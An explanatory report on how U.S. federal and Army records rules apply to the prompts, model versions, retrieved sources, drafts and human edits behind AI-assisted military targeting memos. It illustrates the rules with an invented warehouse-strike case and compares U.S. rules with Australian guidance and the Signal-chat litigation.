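# Recording Prompts, Model Versions and Human Edits in Official Military Decision Records

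## What a record of an AI-assisted military decision would contain

A military decision record is the documents and data that an armed force keeps to show what it decided, on what basis and by whose authority. For a planned strike, it usually consists of a signed approval and a supporting file. American analysts build that file as an electronic target folder. They draw on several intelligence sources, submit the candidate target to intelligence agencies for vetting, and then ask a commander to approve it, according to the DoD Cyber Exchange's *Build and maintain target materials*, a Defense Department job description. Before vetting, the folder needs at least minimal entries on collateral damage and on the intelligence the strike would gain or lose, according to the Joint Staff manual discussed in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*.

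Much of this material is prose of a kind that staffs have begun to write with language models. The signature still shows who took responsibility for the text, but not which model staff used, what anyone asked it, which documents it worked from, or what people changed afterwards.

### Who uses the record

An officer who takes over a headquarters in the middle of an operation reads the record to find out why a target is on the list. Investigators and congressional staff read it to establish who knew what. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) covers both uses. It requires agencies to keep records that help officials and their successors act, allow proper scrutiny by Congress, and protect the rights of people whom the government's actions directly affect. Historians read the record decades later. President Obama's 2011 memorandum on government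 records, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title, called the records that agencies send to the National Archives "the prism through which future generations will understand and learn" from official decisions.

Lawyers need a more exact record. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which lets commanders attack despite some doubt about a target if they decide in good faith on the information available at the time and take feasible precautions to verify that the target is a military objective. The revision also describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, as the Department of Defense explained when it announced the change. A lawyer applying this standard a year later has to work out what information the staff had that day, because facts that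 emerged after the strike don't count for or against the commander.

### How a language model comes to draft part of it

The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* defines a language model for military lawyers roughly as software that encodes relationships among large amounts of training data and uses them to calculate the most probable response to a prompt. A prompt is the text, with any attached files, that a person or program gives the model. Many tools also search for documents that look relevant and give them to the model along with the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

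Some of these models are now part of decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends a military decision which a person then makes. Militaries have used such systems for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that the traditional ones follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input, as with a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A staff can document that sort of calculation by keeping the formula and the numbers. A language model's output is harder to document. When Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military materials it could usefully summarize, and repeated the conversation on another day, it added new items for no apparent reason. Copilot ran on a much older model then, and how well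 anyone can reproduce a logged output today is a separate technical question. Even so, the final text and a rough memory of the request document a model's output much less well than the formula and the numbers document a traditional calculation.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists the automatic production of situation updates, mission reports and fragmentary orders (short orders that amend an earlier one) among the functions of a modern decision-support system. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. All U.S. combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, citing unpublished Palantir documentation, reports that Maven's language-model tools include one that analyzes documents users upload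 and another that provides interactive assistants. If a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* is right, Maven also evaluates the legal grounds for a strike, though it isn't clear that a language model does this.

In May 2025 the Army's 41st Field Artillery Brigade tested CamoGPT, a language model on the military's secret-level network, during a five-day training cycle. Planners gave it typed prompts and structured documents: the expected enemy layout, a list of high-value targets, surveillance overlays, ammunition forecasts and maneuver plans. In under five minutes, the model returned several courses of action, each with prioritized targets and a firing sequence, according to Maxwell, Roger and Davis in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo*. The model was weak on deception and on coordinating fires with maneuver,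 and it could not analyze terrain, so the planners supplied the context. A reader of the finished plan could not tell which parts came from the model and which from the planners.

### An invented strike memo

Every detail of the following case is invented.

An analyst at a headquarters wants to nominate a warehouse as a target. She types into a language-model tool: "Write one paragraph supporting a strike on the warehouse. Cover military use and civilian presence." The tool retrieves three reports. A drone report from last week describes trucks unloading crates at night. An informant's report from last month identifies the building as a rocket store. A ground survey from two years ago records that a patrol found nobody living in or beside it.

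The model's first draft is long and ends with the sentence "A survey two years ago found no civilian presence." The analyst asks for a shorter version, which ends "No civilian presence was observed." A military lawyer changes that sentence to "Available reporting indicates no civilian presence." The commander opens the memo and signs it four minutes later without changes. After the strike, a relief agency reports that a family had been living in the back of the warehouse, and an investigator opens the file.

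If the file holds only the signed page, the investigator has a measured sentence about civilians, a date and a name. She can't tell how old the reporting was or that software drafted the paragraph.

### What each addition would show

**The prompt** shows an investigator what the analyst asked the model to do. Here she asked it to support a strike, so the paragraph was one-sided from the start. That isn't improper, since somebody has to write the case for a target. But a commander who took the paragraph for a neutral assessment misread it, and without the prompt an investigator would have no reason to ask him about it. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) already requires system owners to capture prompts along with outputs and iterations. A prompt is weaker evidence of what the analyst believed, because she may have done a careful assessment the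 day before and used the model only to write it up.

**The retrieved sources** probably matter most in this case. From the three reports, the investigator learns that only the survey deals with civilians, and that it is two years old. The drone report is recent but doesn't mention people, which is not the same as reporting that there were none. She also learns that week-old footage existed, so she can ask whether someone could have checked it for signs of a family. That question bears directly on the "feasible precautions" in the manual. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the law of war) argues that a reasonable targeting decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources' quality and credibility, the remaining uncertainties and the possible alternative explanations.

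A saved list of sources would also expose a source that does not exist. An Army doctrine writer told Task & Purpose that the most common error he and his colleagues see from these tools is an invented citation, such as a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones that nobody can find. The record need not include copies of the reports, which are already stored in other systems. A pointer to each is enough as long as nobody alters or deletes the original. However, the list would not include reports the search missed, such as a newer one on the warehouse.

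**The model identifier** is the exact name and version of the model, with the settings it ran under, such as any standing instructions from the operator and the amount of randomness allowed in its answers. It helps a staff trace the effects of a flaw discovered later, though it doesn't by itself explain the warehouse strike. If engineers find after six months that one version tends to drop dates when it shortens a text, a staff that logged identifiers can pull every memo for which that version was used. Without those logs, the staff would have to either recheck all of its memos or trust all of them.

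The record would name the model and its version as well as the product, because the model behind a product can change. Maven gets its language models from outside companies through Palantir's platform, and it used Anthropic's Claude up to the time CSIS wrote. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered agencies to move off Claude within six months, and three other companies reached agreements to provide models on classified networks. Two memos that credit "Maven" could therefore come from different models. Models are also changing for the Pentagon's wider workforce. In March 2026 an official promised newer models "very soon" to a department with more than a million AI users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Surpasses 1 Million AI Users* (2026).

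**The intermediate drafts** change what the investigator thinks went wrong. Until she reads them, she might suppose that nobody on the staff knew the survey's age. The drafts show that the age was on the analyst's screen and that the software, not a person, dropped it when the analyst asked for a shorter version. According to a Defense Department handout, the *Working Papers Quick Reference Guide* (2010), later readers may need drafts and supporting papers to understand which options officials considered and why they chose one. Software that produces several courses of action in five minutes creates far more rejected options than a human staff would. Maxwell and colleagues note that version control was still a planned feature of CamoGPT after the May 2025 trial.

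**The human changes** are kept as an edit history, which shows who altered the model's draft, when and how. Here the investigator sees that the lawyer weakened the claim about civilians without adding a date. He may not have seen the survey, or he may have thought "available reporting" was warning enough. She can't tell which from the edit, but she now knows whom to ask. The history is also relevant to a promise that officials make about these systems. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper of U.S. Central Command wrote in March 2026, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. An edit history is one of the few places to look for the human part of that decision, though it is easy to read too much into it. The commander changed nothing and signed within four minutes. He may have approved the memo with little thought, or he may have had an hour's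 briefing on the warehouse that morning. The four minutes come from an audit trail, a time-ordered log of prompts, outputs and user actions, which would not include the briefing.

### Records, non-records and schedules

Whether an American staff must keep any of this depends first on a duty that dates from 1950. Section 3101 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the head of every federal agency to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of the agency's decisions, among other things. It must be good enough to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's actions.

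Section 3301 of the U.S. Code defines the material that the duty covers. A federal record is recorded information, in any form, that an agency made or received under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of the agency's activities or because of the information in it. Since 2014 the definition has expressly included digital information, so a prompt's form does not disqualify it. The dispute is over whether a prompt is "appropriate for preservation", which the regulations leave largely to the agency's judgment. The Archivist of the United States can overrule that judgment with a binding determination.

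Anything outside the definition is a non-record, and an agency may delete it without asking the National Archives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency must keep a draft or other working file as a record if staff circulated it to someone other than its creator for official purposes and it contains unique information, such as a substantive comment, that helps explain a decision. The lawyer's marked-up copy of the warehouse memo seems to meet this test. The first draft, the only one that included the survey's age, probably does not, because the analyst never circulated it. One could argue that the software was the creator and the analyst the other reader, but the rule dates from 2009, and its drafters are very unlikely to have had that in mind. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, makes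 the status of such material depend mainly on how the agency uses it.

The model identifier and the edit history look more like metadata. The glossary in the Code of Federal Regulations, *What definitions apply to the regulations in Subchapter B?*, describes metadata as preserved contextual information about an electronic document's history, tracking or management. An electronic record includes whatever metadata the agency decides its business requires. On that reading, a staff that sees no need for the model's version number can leave it out.

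A records schedule, approved by the National Archives, sets how long an agency keeps a given type of record and whether it may then destroy it. Until a schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent. An agency that declared every prompt a record but had no schedule covering them would have to keep them all indefinitely. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose chat service, had received more than 6.9 million uploaded documents and run 870,000 AI agent sessions when CDO Magazine reported on it.

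A fuller record would let a later reviewer trace a sentence like the one about the warehouse back to its source. It would also take up storage, put classified material in more files that need protection, and use staff time that the model was meant to save. In his 2011 memorandum, Obama warned that too much information could itself lead to "lost records".

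## The National Archives memo of August 2026

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent federal agencies a memo on how the Federal Records Act applies to material that people make with AI. William Fischer, the acting Chief Records Officer for the U.S. government, signed the cover note, numbered AC 11.2026. Chatbots were by then an ordinary office tool, and in May an official had counted more than 3.4 million users across the government, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

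The memo is the closest thing a military staff has to a government-wide answer on whether the prompt used to produce a strike memo belongs in the official record. It covers only the Federal Records Act. Fischer's note disclaims any policy on AI governance, evidence in lawsuits, privacy, security or ethics, so a staff that may delete a prompt under the memo might still have to keep it for a lawsuit.

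The memo's main position is that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Whether a record exists depends on what the agency then does with the material.

### What makes a prompt a record

The National Archives starts from the statutory definition of a federal record and relies mostly on the part about preservation. An analyst who types prompts at work does so in the course of her duties, but that alone doesn't make them federal records.

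Under the memo's definitions of the statute's terms, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" text on an outside AI platform such as ChatGPT or Claude until someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. "Preserved" means filed or stored systematically. "Appropriate for preservation" covers material that an agency ought to keep even though none of its policies mentions it.

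A records officer then looks at the circumstances. Did the agency use the material in official business, rely on it in making a decision, circulate it, build it into its systems, or control it? Does some business or legal obligation require keeping it? The National Archives doesn't rank these factors or say how many are enough, and it leaves the principal responsibility for deciding with each agency. It does give examples of how the answers are likely to come out:

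| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for official purposes beyond personal convenience | Early research questions that the employee never saved in an agency system, shared or used |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails | Captured by the agency and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept only to refresh an employee's memory, or never acted on |
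| Meeting summaries | Circulated, or serving as the official record of the meeting | Notes for the user's own recollection |
| Software | Code and models written by or for the agency, and commercial products that it significantly modified | Commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT as sold |
| Data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Purchased data that the agency must return to the vendor after training |

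A prompt belongs in the middle column only if the analyst used it officially or passed it on, and someone saved it in an agency system. In a Mastodon post, Marcum (2026) wrote that prompts are records "but only if they're maintained on agency systems", and added that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment on the policy. His summary is a little too strict, because the memo still counts unsaved material as a record if it is appropriate for preservation, but a busy staff will probably read the list the way he did.

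The memo discusses audit trails in the most detail. Some AI products let each user switch this log on or off, and a log that an employee keeps for her own convenience is a personal file. Even if an agency logs everything that all its employees do, "mere retention of the audit trail within the AI system" doesn't make the log a record. In the memo's example, a security office copies the log of an employee's AI use for a certain period to investigate him for suspected misuse of resources, which makes the copy a record.

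That order of events suits a personnel inquiry, where suspicion usually comes soon after the conduct, better than it suits a strike investigation. A report that a family was living in a building may arrive months after the strike. Until somebody captures the log for an official purpose, the agency can delete it as a non-record without asking anyone.

Another of the memo's examples better supports keeping prompts. Federal employees who handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) sometimes have to swear to how they searched for documents. If they searched with AI, the National Archives notes, their agency may decide that they must keep the prompts in each case file as evidence of the search. A commander who says that his staff took feasible precautions to check for civilians is also describing a search, and may have to defend it. His command could likewise require staff to keep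 prompts in its target files, although the memo doesn't oblige it to.

### Destroying a record under General Records Schedule 5.2

An agency may destroy a record only under an approved schedule. For much AI material, the memo points to General Records Schedule 5.2, a government-wide schedule for short-lived records. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs only briefly, and item 020 covers intermediary records, which the agency uses to create a later record.

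According to the memo's one-line summaries, an agency can destroy transitory records it no longer needs, and intermediary records as soon as the later records exist. Taken alone, these summaries would allow a staff to destroy nearly every prompt and draft behind a strike memo as soon as the strike memo is signed.

The schedule is narrower than the memo's summary of it. Under the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), an intermediary record must exist "for the sole purpose of creating a subsequent record". The agency must also not need it to meet legal or financial obligations or to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making", and the same condition applies to transitory records. The memo's summary of item 010, which covers transitory records, mentions legal and financial obligations but leaves out decision-making. Its summary of item 020, which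 covers intermediary records, leaves out all the conditions and shortens the timing rule. Under the schedule, the agency must keep an intermediary record until the final record exists or until it no longer needs the intermediary record for business, whichever is later.

The differences matter because the authority to destroy records comes from the schedule. A records officer who worked only from the memo's summary could destroy more than the schedule allows. No newer schedule had replaced the 2023 text. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which the department updated in the same month as the memo, still contains the decision-making condition for both items.

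The Energy Department also added its own time limits. Its staff destroy electronic intermediary records when they are 180 days old, and transitory records no later than that. A command that kept drafts for 180 days, rather than deleting them at signature, would still have them if a complaint about a strike came in after three months.

Item 010's exclusions don't seem to have been written with language models in mind. The item doesn't cover data output files that summarize "unscheduled electronic records", or extracts from a process that changes the source's content so much that it "effectively" creates a new data file. A model that turns three intelligence reports into one paragraph does something quite similar. If the paragraph counts as a data output file, the agency needs a specific schedule for it and must keep the paragraph until it has one. It is doubtful that prose counts, since the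 wording suggests database extracts. A staff could also avoid the question by using item 020, which excludes only paper and other source records that the agency has digitized.

Most of the argument over prompts and drafts depends on the conditions in item 020. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples that support both sides. It counts "queries on electronic systems" used to create a later report as intermediary records, which is a fair description of a prompt. Drafts also qualify if they contain no significant changes or annotations and nobody intends to use them further. But item 020 doesn't cover early versions whose comments or annotations show decision-making and are missing from the final record.

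### Applying the rules to the warehouse memo

In the invented case from the previous section, a model dropped the age of a two-year-old survey from a sentence about civilians, a lawyer softened the sentence, and a commander signed it. Suppose the analyst used a tool on the command's own network and nobody copied the exchange elsewhere.

She wrote the prompt for an official purpose, since nominating a target is official business. It is less clear whether anyone "captured and saved" it in an agency system. The tool's history is on the command's network, but under the memo a log that stays only inside an AI system is not a record, and a lawyer for the command could argue that the same applies to a prompt. If that argument is right, the command may delete the prompt the same afternoon.

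If the command files its prompts in the target folder, this one is very probably a record. The command could still lawfully delete it once the commander signs, if it meets the conditions of item 020. The command would argue that the prompt existed only to produce the memo, and that the signed memo is the evidence of the decision. But the prompt is the only evidence that the analyst asked for a case in favor of a strike instead of a neutral assessment, which affects how much weight the commander should have given the paragraph. That objection seems stronger for a strike, but the command's reading is clearly right for a prompt asking the model to tidy up a bus timetable.

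**The retrieved sources.** A note in item 020 allows agencies to destroy copies they extract from one system for use in another, but it doesn't cover the system the copies came from. The command could therefore delete the copies of the three reports that the tool gave the model, while the originals stay in the intelligence systems for as long as those systems' schedules require. An investigator could find the survey there, but she couldn't tell that the tool had retrieved it, because only the tool's log lists the retrieved reports.

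The memo doesn't require a model version number to be attached to saved output. Commercial software isn't a record unless the agency or a contractor significantly modifies it, but documents about buying and running it are generally records. An investigator could use the contract files to work out which models a command had in a given month, and perhaps when it switched from one to another, but she would need the version number to learn which model wrote a particular paragraph.

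The memo lists uncirculated preliminary drafts as non-records. This follows the working-file rule (Title 36 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 1222.12(c), 2014), which treats a draft as a record only if it reached someone other than its creator for an official purpose and contains unique information. FindLaw's copy, stored in June 2026, has the same wording.

The analyst never sent her first draft to anyone, so it probably falls outside the rule. But the rule also covers drafts that staff "made available" to others. If the tool keeps its sessions in a workspace that the whole targeting team can open, she arguably made the draft available to her colleagues, and the remaining question is whether she did so for an official purpose.

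Older guidance makes this draft look especially disposable. The Pentagon handout on working papers, hosted by Washington Headquarters Services, allows staff to discard drafts that contain only corrections or "editorial or stylistic changes". A human editor who cuts a paragraph to half its length usually knows which facts she is dropping, but here the analyst asked for a shorter text and the software dropped the date. A clerk comparing the two versions could sincerely classify the difference as stylistic.

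Of the human changes, the lawyer's edit has the best protection, because his marked-up version meets both conditions of the working-file rule. The command also couldn't easily destroy that version under item 020, since the signed memo contains his new wording but not the wording he rejected. The log entry showing that the commander signed after four minutes has less protection. As part of the audit trail, it becomes a record only if someone captures and uses it.

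If a staff followed the most permissive reading, an investigator would be left with the signed memo, the lawyer's change, and three intelligence reports stored in other systems with no link to the memo.

Other rules can require more. The Joint Staff and the combatant commands have their own records manual, CJCSM 5760.01, and the National Archives tells agencies to schedule a finished product as they would if no AI had been involved. If the schedule for a command's target files covers the supporting papers as well as the approval, then a prompt filed with those papers is kept as long as they are. Similarly, in the memo's security office example, the agency's file plan puts reports of employee activity in the investigative case file, so the log has to go there too. A command could write a similar one-sentence rule for prompts. Army staffs have less choice, because in 2025 the U.S. Army ordered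 its system owners to capture prompts and outputs.

### The e-mail precedent

The best legal argument that a finished document can't replace the electronic material behind it comes from an older case, *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, which concerned e-mail in the White House and at the National Security Council. The government argued that staff could print the messages that mattered and then erase the electronic versions as extra copies. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that the printouts didn't replace the originals because they could lack information about who had sent or received a message and when. *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quotes the *Armstrong* trial court's finding that the record-keeping system broke the law because "it does not save all the information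 contained in these electronic records".

A signed page kept without the prompt, the sources and the model's name is like the warehouse memo, a printout missing its header. In both cases the surviving text is accurate as far as it goes, but the reader can't tell how it came about.

The analogy to *Armstrong* is weaker than it looks. The e-mails in that case were already records, and the court had to decide whether an incomplete copy could replace them. Under the memo, an unsaved prompt generally isn't a record, so the signed page isn't an incomplete copy of one. The sender and time were also part of each e-mail, whereas a prompt is a separate document written before the signed page. It is closer to an officer's note asking an assistant for a draft, and *Armstrong* didn't hold that agencies must keep every such note. Item 020 also explicitly lets agencies destroy many of the drafts and queries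 behind a finished document, as long as the item's conditions are met.

*Armstrong* fits much better when a command does save a model's output. If the tool attaches the prompt, time, model version and list of sources to each paragraph it produces, and a clerk pastes only the paragraph into the target folder, the clerk has done roughly what the White House did with its printouts. The case therefore supports keeping an output together with its context, but it gives little support for requiring a command to save the output at all.

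### The objection that agencies can avoid making records

The sharpest published criticism came a month after the memo, in the online law journal Just Security. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins 2026) argues that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight".

The memo's list makes this a serious worry, because saving a prompt in an agency system is part of what makes it a record, and the agency decides what its systems save. An agency that turns logging off has fewer records and, at least going by the list, hasn't destroyed anything it had a duty to keep. Yet the Federal Records Act requires agency heads to document their decisions adequately as well as to preserve that documentation. Most of the memo is about the status of existing material, and it gives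 little guidance to an officer who wants to know which AI exchanges he must document.

The memo can reasonably be defended. Congress could have made all information that passes through an agency a record, but it chose a narrower definition. No one expects a staff officer to file each web search or write down what he asked a colleague while drafting. The National Archives also repeats the standards that an agency's own policies must meet, such as allowing proper scrutiny by Congress. A command that used a model to support strikes and kept no trace of how it did so would have trouble showing that its policy met those standards, whatever the list implies about a single prompt. Switching off the log also doesn't settle whether material is a record, because unsaved material can still be appropriate for preservation.

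This reply is a reasonable reading of the law, but it helps less in practice because the command that decides whether the prompt was appropriate for preservation also benefits from a sparse record. The comparison with a colleague also fails. An investigator can ask a colleague what he was told and which reports he looked at, and he may remember, but she can't get that information from the model if the log is gone.

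Some lawyers presume the opposite. Reason's *Are the Government’s Conversations with AI Accessible Under Public Records Laws* (2026) excerpts an article by the media lawyer Steve Zansberg, who argues that prompts and outputs used for public business should generally count as records open to requests under FOIA and similar state laws. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that because a chatbot's answer results from the prompt, the data and the programming together, the public should be able to see all three, just as it can learn which people helped to make a policy.

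Journalists have already obtained such material under state law. In Washington State, they found that half of a mayor's letter seeking funds for a Native American tribe was copied word for word from ChatGPT. The Texas Department of Transportation released many employee conversations with the chatbot. Federal agencies have been less forthcoming. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release the prompts behind some of its policies, citing the privilege that protects internal deliberations. Agencies use that privilege to withhold records, so the refusal didn't rest on a claim that prompts aren't records. By September 2026, no court had published a decision on chatbot conversations under FOIA or any state equivalent.

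A win for Zansberg's side might not change much for targeting, because prompts behind a strike would usually be classified, and FOIA exempts classified information. The people who need those prompts are mostly inspectors, military investigators and congressional committees. They can get documents without FOIA, but only if the documents still exist.

### How Australia handles the same material

The National Archives of Australia (2026) updated its guidance in September 2026, a few weeks after the American memo. Unlike the memo, the guidance starts by treating any AI-generated content that an Australian government agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. The agency then decides how long to keep the record, and may destroy minor drafts, unused research and other low-value material under its ordinary housekeeping policy.

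In routine office work, the two systems probably lead to similar results. The Australian archivists expect most prompts to have little lasting value. They consider chat logs generally disposable and warn against keeping them forever by accident, since some common assistants store them permanently by default. Keeping too much, they say, takes more storage, makes authoritative records harder to find, slows answers to information requests, and leaves classified material exposed for longer than necessary. The same problems would apply to the Pentagon. The archivists advise staff to save the relevant exchange rather than the whole chat session.

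The results differ more as the stakes rise. Australian agencies need to keep prompts, inputs, source data and metadata when they are needed to put a retained output in context or to show how someone reached a decision. The more significant the record, or the more a decision relied on AI, the stronger the case for keeping this supporting material. A model's draft can count as a major draft if it was good enough to need little further work. Agencies must also keep outputs that contribute significantly to a final record on a high-risk matter.

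Under those rules, the command would have to keep the model's output for the warehouse paragraph, and it would need a good reason not to keep the prompt and the list of reports. The paragraph concerned a lethal strike, the commander relied on it, and the humans changed one sentence. Reliance in decision-making is also a factor in the American memo, but there it helps determine whether a prompt is a record, while in Australia it determines how much of the surrounding material the agency should save.

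The Australian guidance is stricter still for AI built into business systems that make or materially inform decisions. Such systems are closer to Maven than to an office chatbot. Agencies may need to keep individual recommendations, inputs, instructions and system logs, as well as records of how they designed and tested the system. If the technology can't provide this evidence, they should do a thorough risk analysis of whether it is suitable. The archivists see a greater need to keep instructions and activity logs for AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, but they have not yet issued specific advice.

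The Australian approach is still not a firm rule, because each agency judges the risk and writes its own business rules. An agency that prefers a thin record can find support for one in the guidance. But it can't so easily avoid the question by never saving anything, because the material was a record from the moment the model produced it. Under the guidance, agencies should also keep logs long enough for staff to copy what they need, and make sure they can suspend automatic deletion when an inquiry begins. Those two measures alone would help a strike investigator considerably.

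### What a court could enforce

If an American command deleted its prompts and an outside group believed this was illegal, a court would have limited power to act. The recent litigation over the messaging app Signal shows these limits.

In March 2025 senior officials coordinated strikes in Yemen in a Signal chat, with messages set to delete automatically. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other agency heads under the Federal Records Act. The court applied limits that the D.C. Circuit had set in 1991, in an earlier Armstrong ruling. Under those limits, a private group can sue over inadequate agency rules, or over a refusal by the agency head or the Archivist to ask the Attorney General to act, but not over employees' destruction of records in breach of the rules.

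American Oversight challenged the written policies, but the court denied that part of its request for a preliminary injunction because the policies did not allow officials to destroy records that they should keep. The Defense Department's policy requires employees who use an unofficial messaging account to copy the message to an official one within 20 days. The court read the agencies' policies as covering any message about government business, whether it concerned "the planning of an office holiday party or an airstrike".

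If the analyst had asked a colleague over Signal to write a paragraph supporting the strike, she would have had 20 days to copy the exchange into an official account, but under the AI memo she may have no duty to save the same exchange with a language model. The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* lets agencies either capture every message with automated tools or have users decide message by message. Agencies could make the same choice for prompts, and automatic capture would spare tired analysts from having to make legal judgments about what to save.

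American Oversight also argued that the agency heads' own behavior amounted to an unwritten policy of deletion. The court wanted evidence of a systematic practice, but the group had alleged only that one person in each agency was deleting messages. The judge contrasted this with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had routinely deleted lower-level employees' e-mail accounts 30 days after they left. A command that set its AI tool to purge every user's history after 30 days would resemble the CDC's practice more than one official's deletions, so a court could probably review it. The plaintiff would still have to show that the purged prompts were records, and the government would cite the August 2026 memo in response.

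The judge granted no relief for Signal messages that had already been deleted, because American Oversight had itself insisted that nobody could recover them. He also declined to order the officials to preserve their remaining chats, because he wasn't persuaded that such an order is available in this kind of suit. He granted only modest relief for chats still at risk. The agency heads had to notify the acting Archivist, who had to ask the Attorney General to step in, though the Attorney General could presumably decline.

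The defendants then reported that the agency heads or their staff knew of no Signal messages containing federal records that were about to disappear. American Oversight objected in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that nobody had sworn to this statement, and argued that it needed discovery to test the claim. By then it opposed dismissal only of its claims about notifying the Archivist and asking the Attorney General to act.

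White House records fall under a different and contested statute, the Presidential Records Act. In the fall of 2026, two leading House Democrats were pressing for records of the president's own AI use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*).

American Oversight could sue only because the press had exposed the chat by accident while some of the messages still existed. The prompts behind a strike are stored on classified networks, so an outsider would rarely learn of a deletion in time to sue. Someone inside the command would have to notice the deletion and report it, and under the memo that person might reasonably conclude that no record had been deleted.

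## The Army's 2025 order to keep prompts and outputs

Army staffs have firmer instructions. A year before the National Archives memo, Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer, ordered the owners of the Army's AI systems to keep prompts. His policy memo, PPM CIO-081, is dated August 26, 2025, and the Army Publishing Directorate posted it on its website, according to *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025).

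Garciga had already said in a July interview, published as Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025), that he had just signed an update to the Army's records and freedom-of-information policy for AI, presumably the same memo. He said that using an AI tool excused nobody from either set of rules, and he thought the federal government was a little behind banks and drug manufacturers, which already have to account for who sees their data. The memo justifies the order more bluntly, warning that the features that make AI fast could also help people get around records rules "on a large scale".

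### All interactions, or only those that qualify

Two parts of the U.S. Army's order are hard to reconcile. One paragraph requires system and application owners to identify, secure and retain all user interactions "as official records", expressly including prompts and AI-generated content. The next paragraph also requires the capture of input, output, iteration, feedback and adaptation, but it requires owners to store prompts and content "as potential records" and identify which elements qualify as official records, based on content, context and purpose. Owners must also check the material against retention schedules and write down the criteria and reasoning they used to classify it.

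If every interaction is already an official record, the owner doesn't need to identify which ones are records. Read literally, the sentence about all interactions covers both an analyst's request for a paragraph supporting a strike and a soldier's request for a retirement toast. Under the sorting steps, the owner could keep the strike request and delete the toast request.

The sorting steps are probably a better guide to what Garciga meant than the sentence about "all user interactions". That sentence follows one that requires owners to manage "records generated through AI systems", which may mean only the material that counts as records. The memo's freedom-of-information paragraph covers prompts and content "that qualify as public records", which suggests that some don't. A Department of Defense records strategy, which deals with data in general, similarly doesn't expect the department to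 bring every piece of captured data under records control. Still, "all user interactions" is unambiguous, and an inspector could reasonably hold a system owner to it.

Even on the milder reading, the order reverses the default in the National Archives memo, which lets an agency delete an unused log without looking at it. An Army system owner must capture everything first, then justify in writing anything they don't keep. In the warehouse case, the draft that included the survey's age would still exist when somebody decided what to keep.

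The order doesn't set a retention period, so an owner who met the conditions in General Records Schedule 5.2 could still destroy an official prompt as an intermediary record. It also doesn't specify how long captured material must wait to be sorted.

The memo also assigns the sorting to the system's owner. For a large AI system, that is usually a program office, which can see thousands of conversations but can't easily tell which of them produced a paragraph in a target folder. The analyst knows which ones did, but the memo gives her no specific part in the decision.

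The "input" that the owner has to capture plainly includes files that the analyst attached, and arguably the reports that the tool retrieved for her. The memo doesn't mention the model's name or version, although it requires interfaces to support "traceability", which would be difficult without them. Human edits are the biggest gap. The owner has to capture the lawyer's change to the sentence about civilians if he made it inside the AI tool, but if he pasted the paragraph into a word processor first, the history that the Army's order protects ends with the model's last output.

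### Coverage depends on who owns the tool

The memo applies to Army headquarters, Army commands, the Army components of the joint combatant commands, direct reporting units, the National Guard and the Reserve. Its distribution list includes U.S. Army Central, the Intelligence and Security Command and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The memo does not bind the Navy or the Air Force, or the combatant commands themselves, which direct most American strikes.

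The order places nearly all of its recordkeeping duties on system owners, so whether an analyst's prompts must be kept depends more on who owns the software than on who employs her. The Army's chief information officer runs the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, a chatbot service now available on the secret network and on higher ones, according to the U.S. Army page for that office. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office endorsed the Workspace for joint headquarters worldwide. If an Air Force officer at a joint headquarters uses it, the system's owner must capture her prompts. The order does not require this when an Army captain uses GenAI.mil, because the Defense Department owns that chatbot platform.

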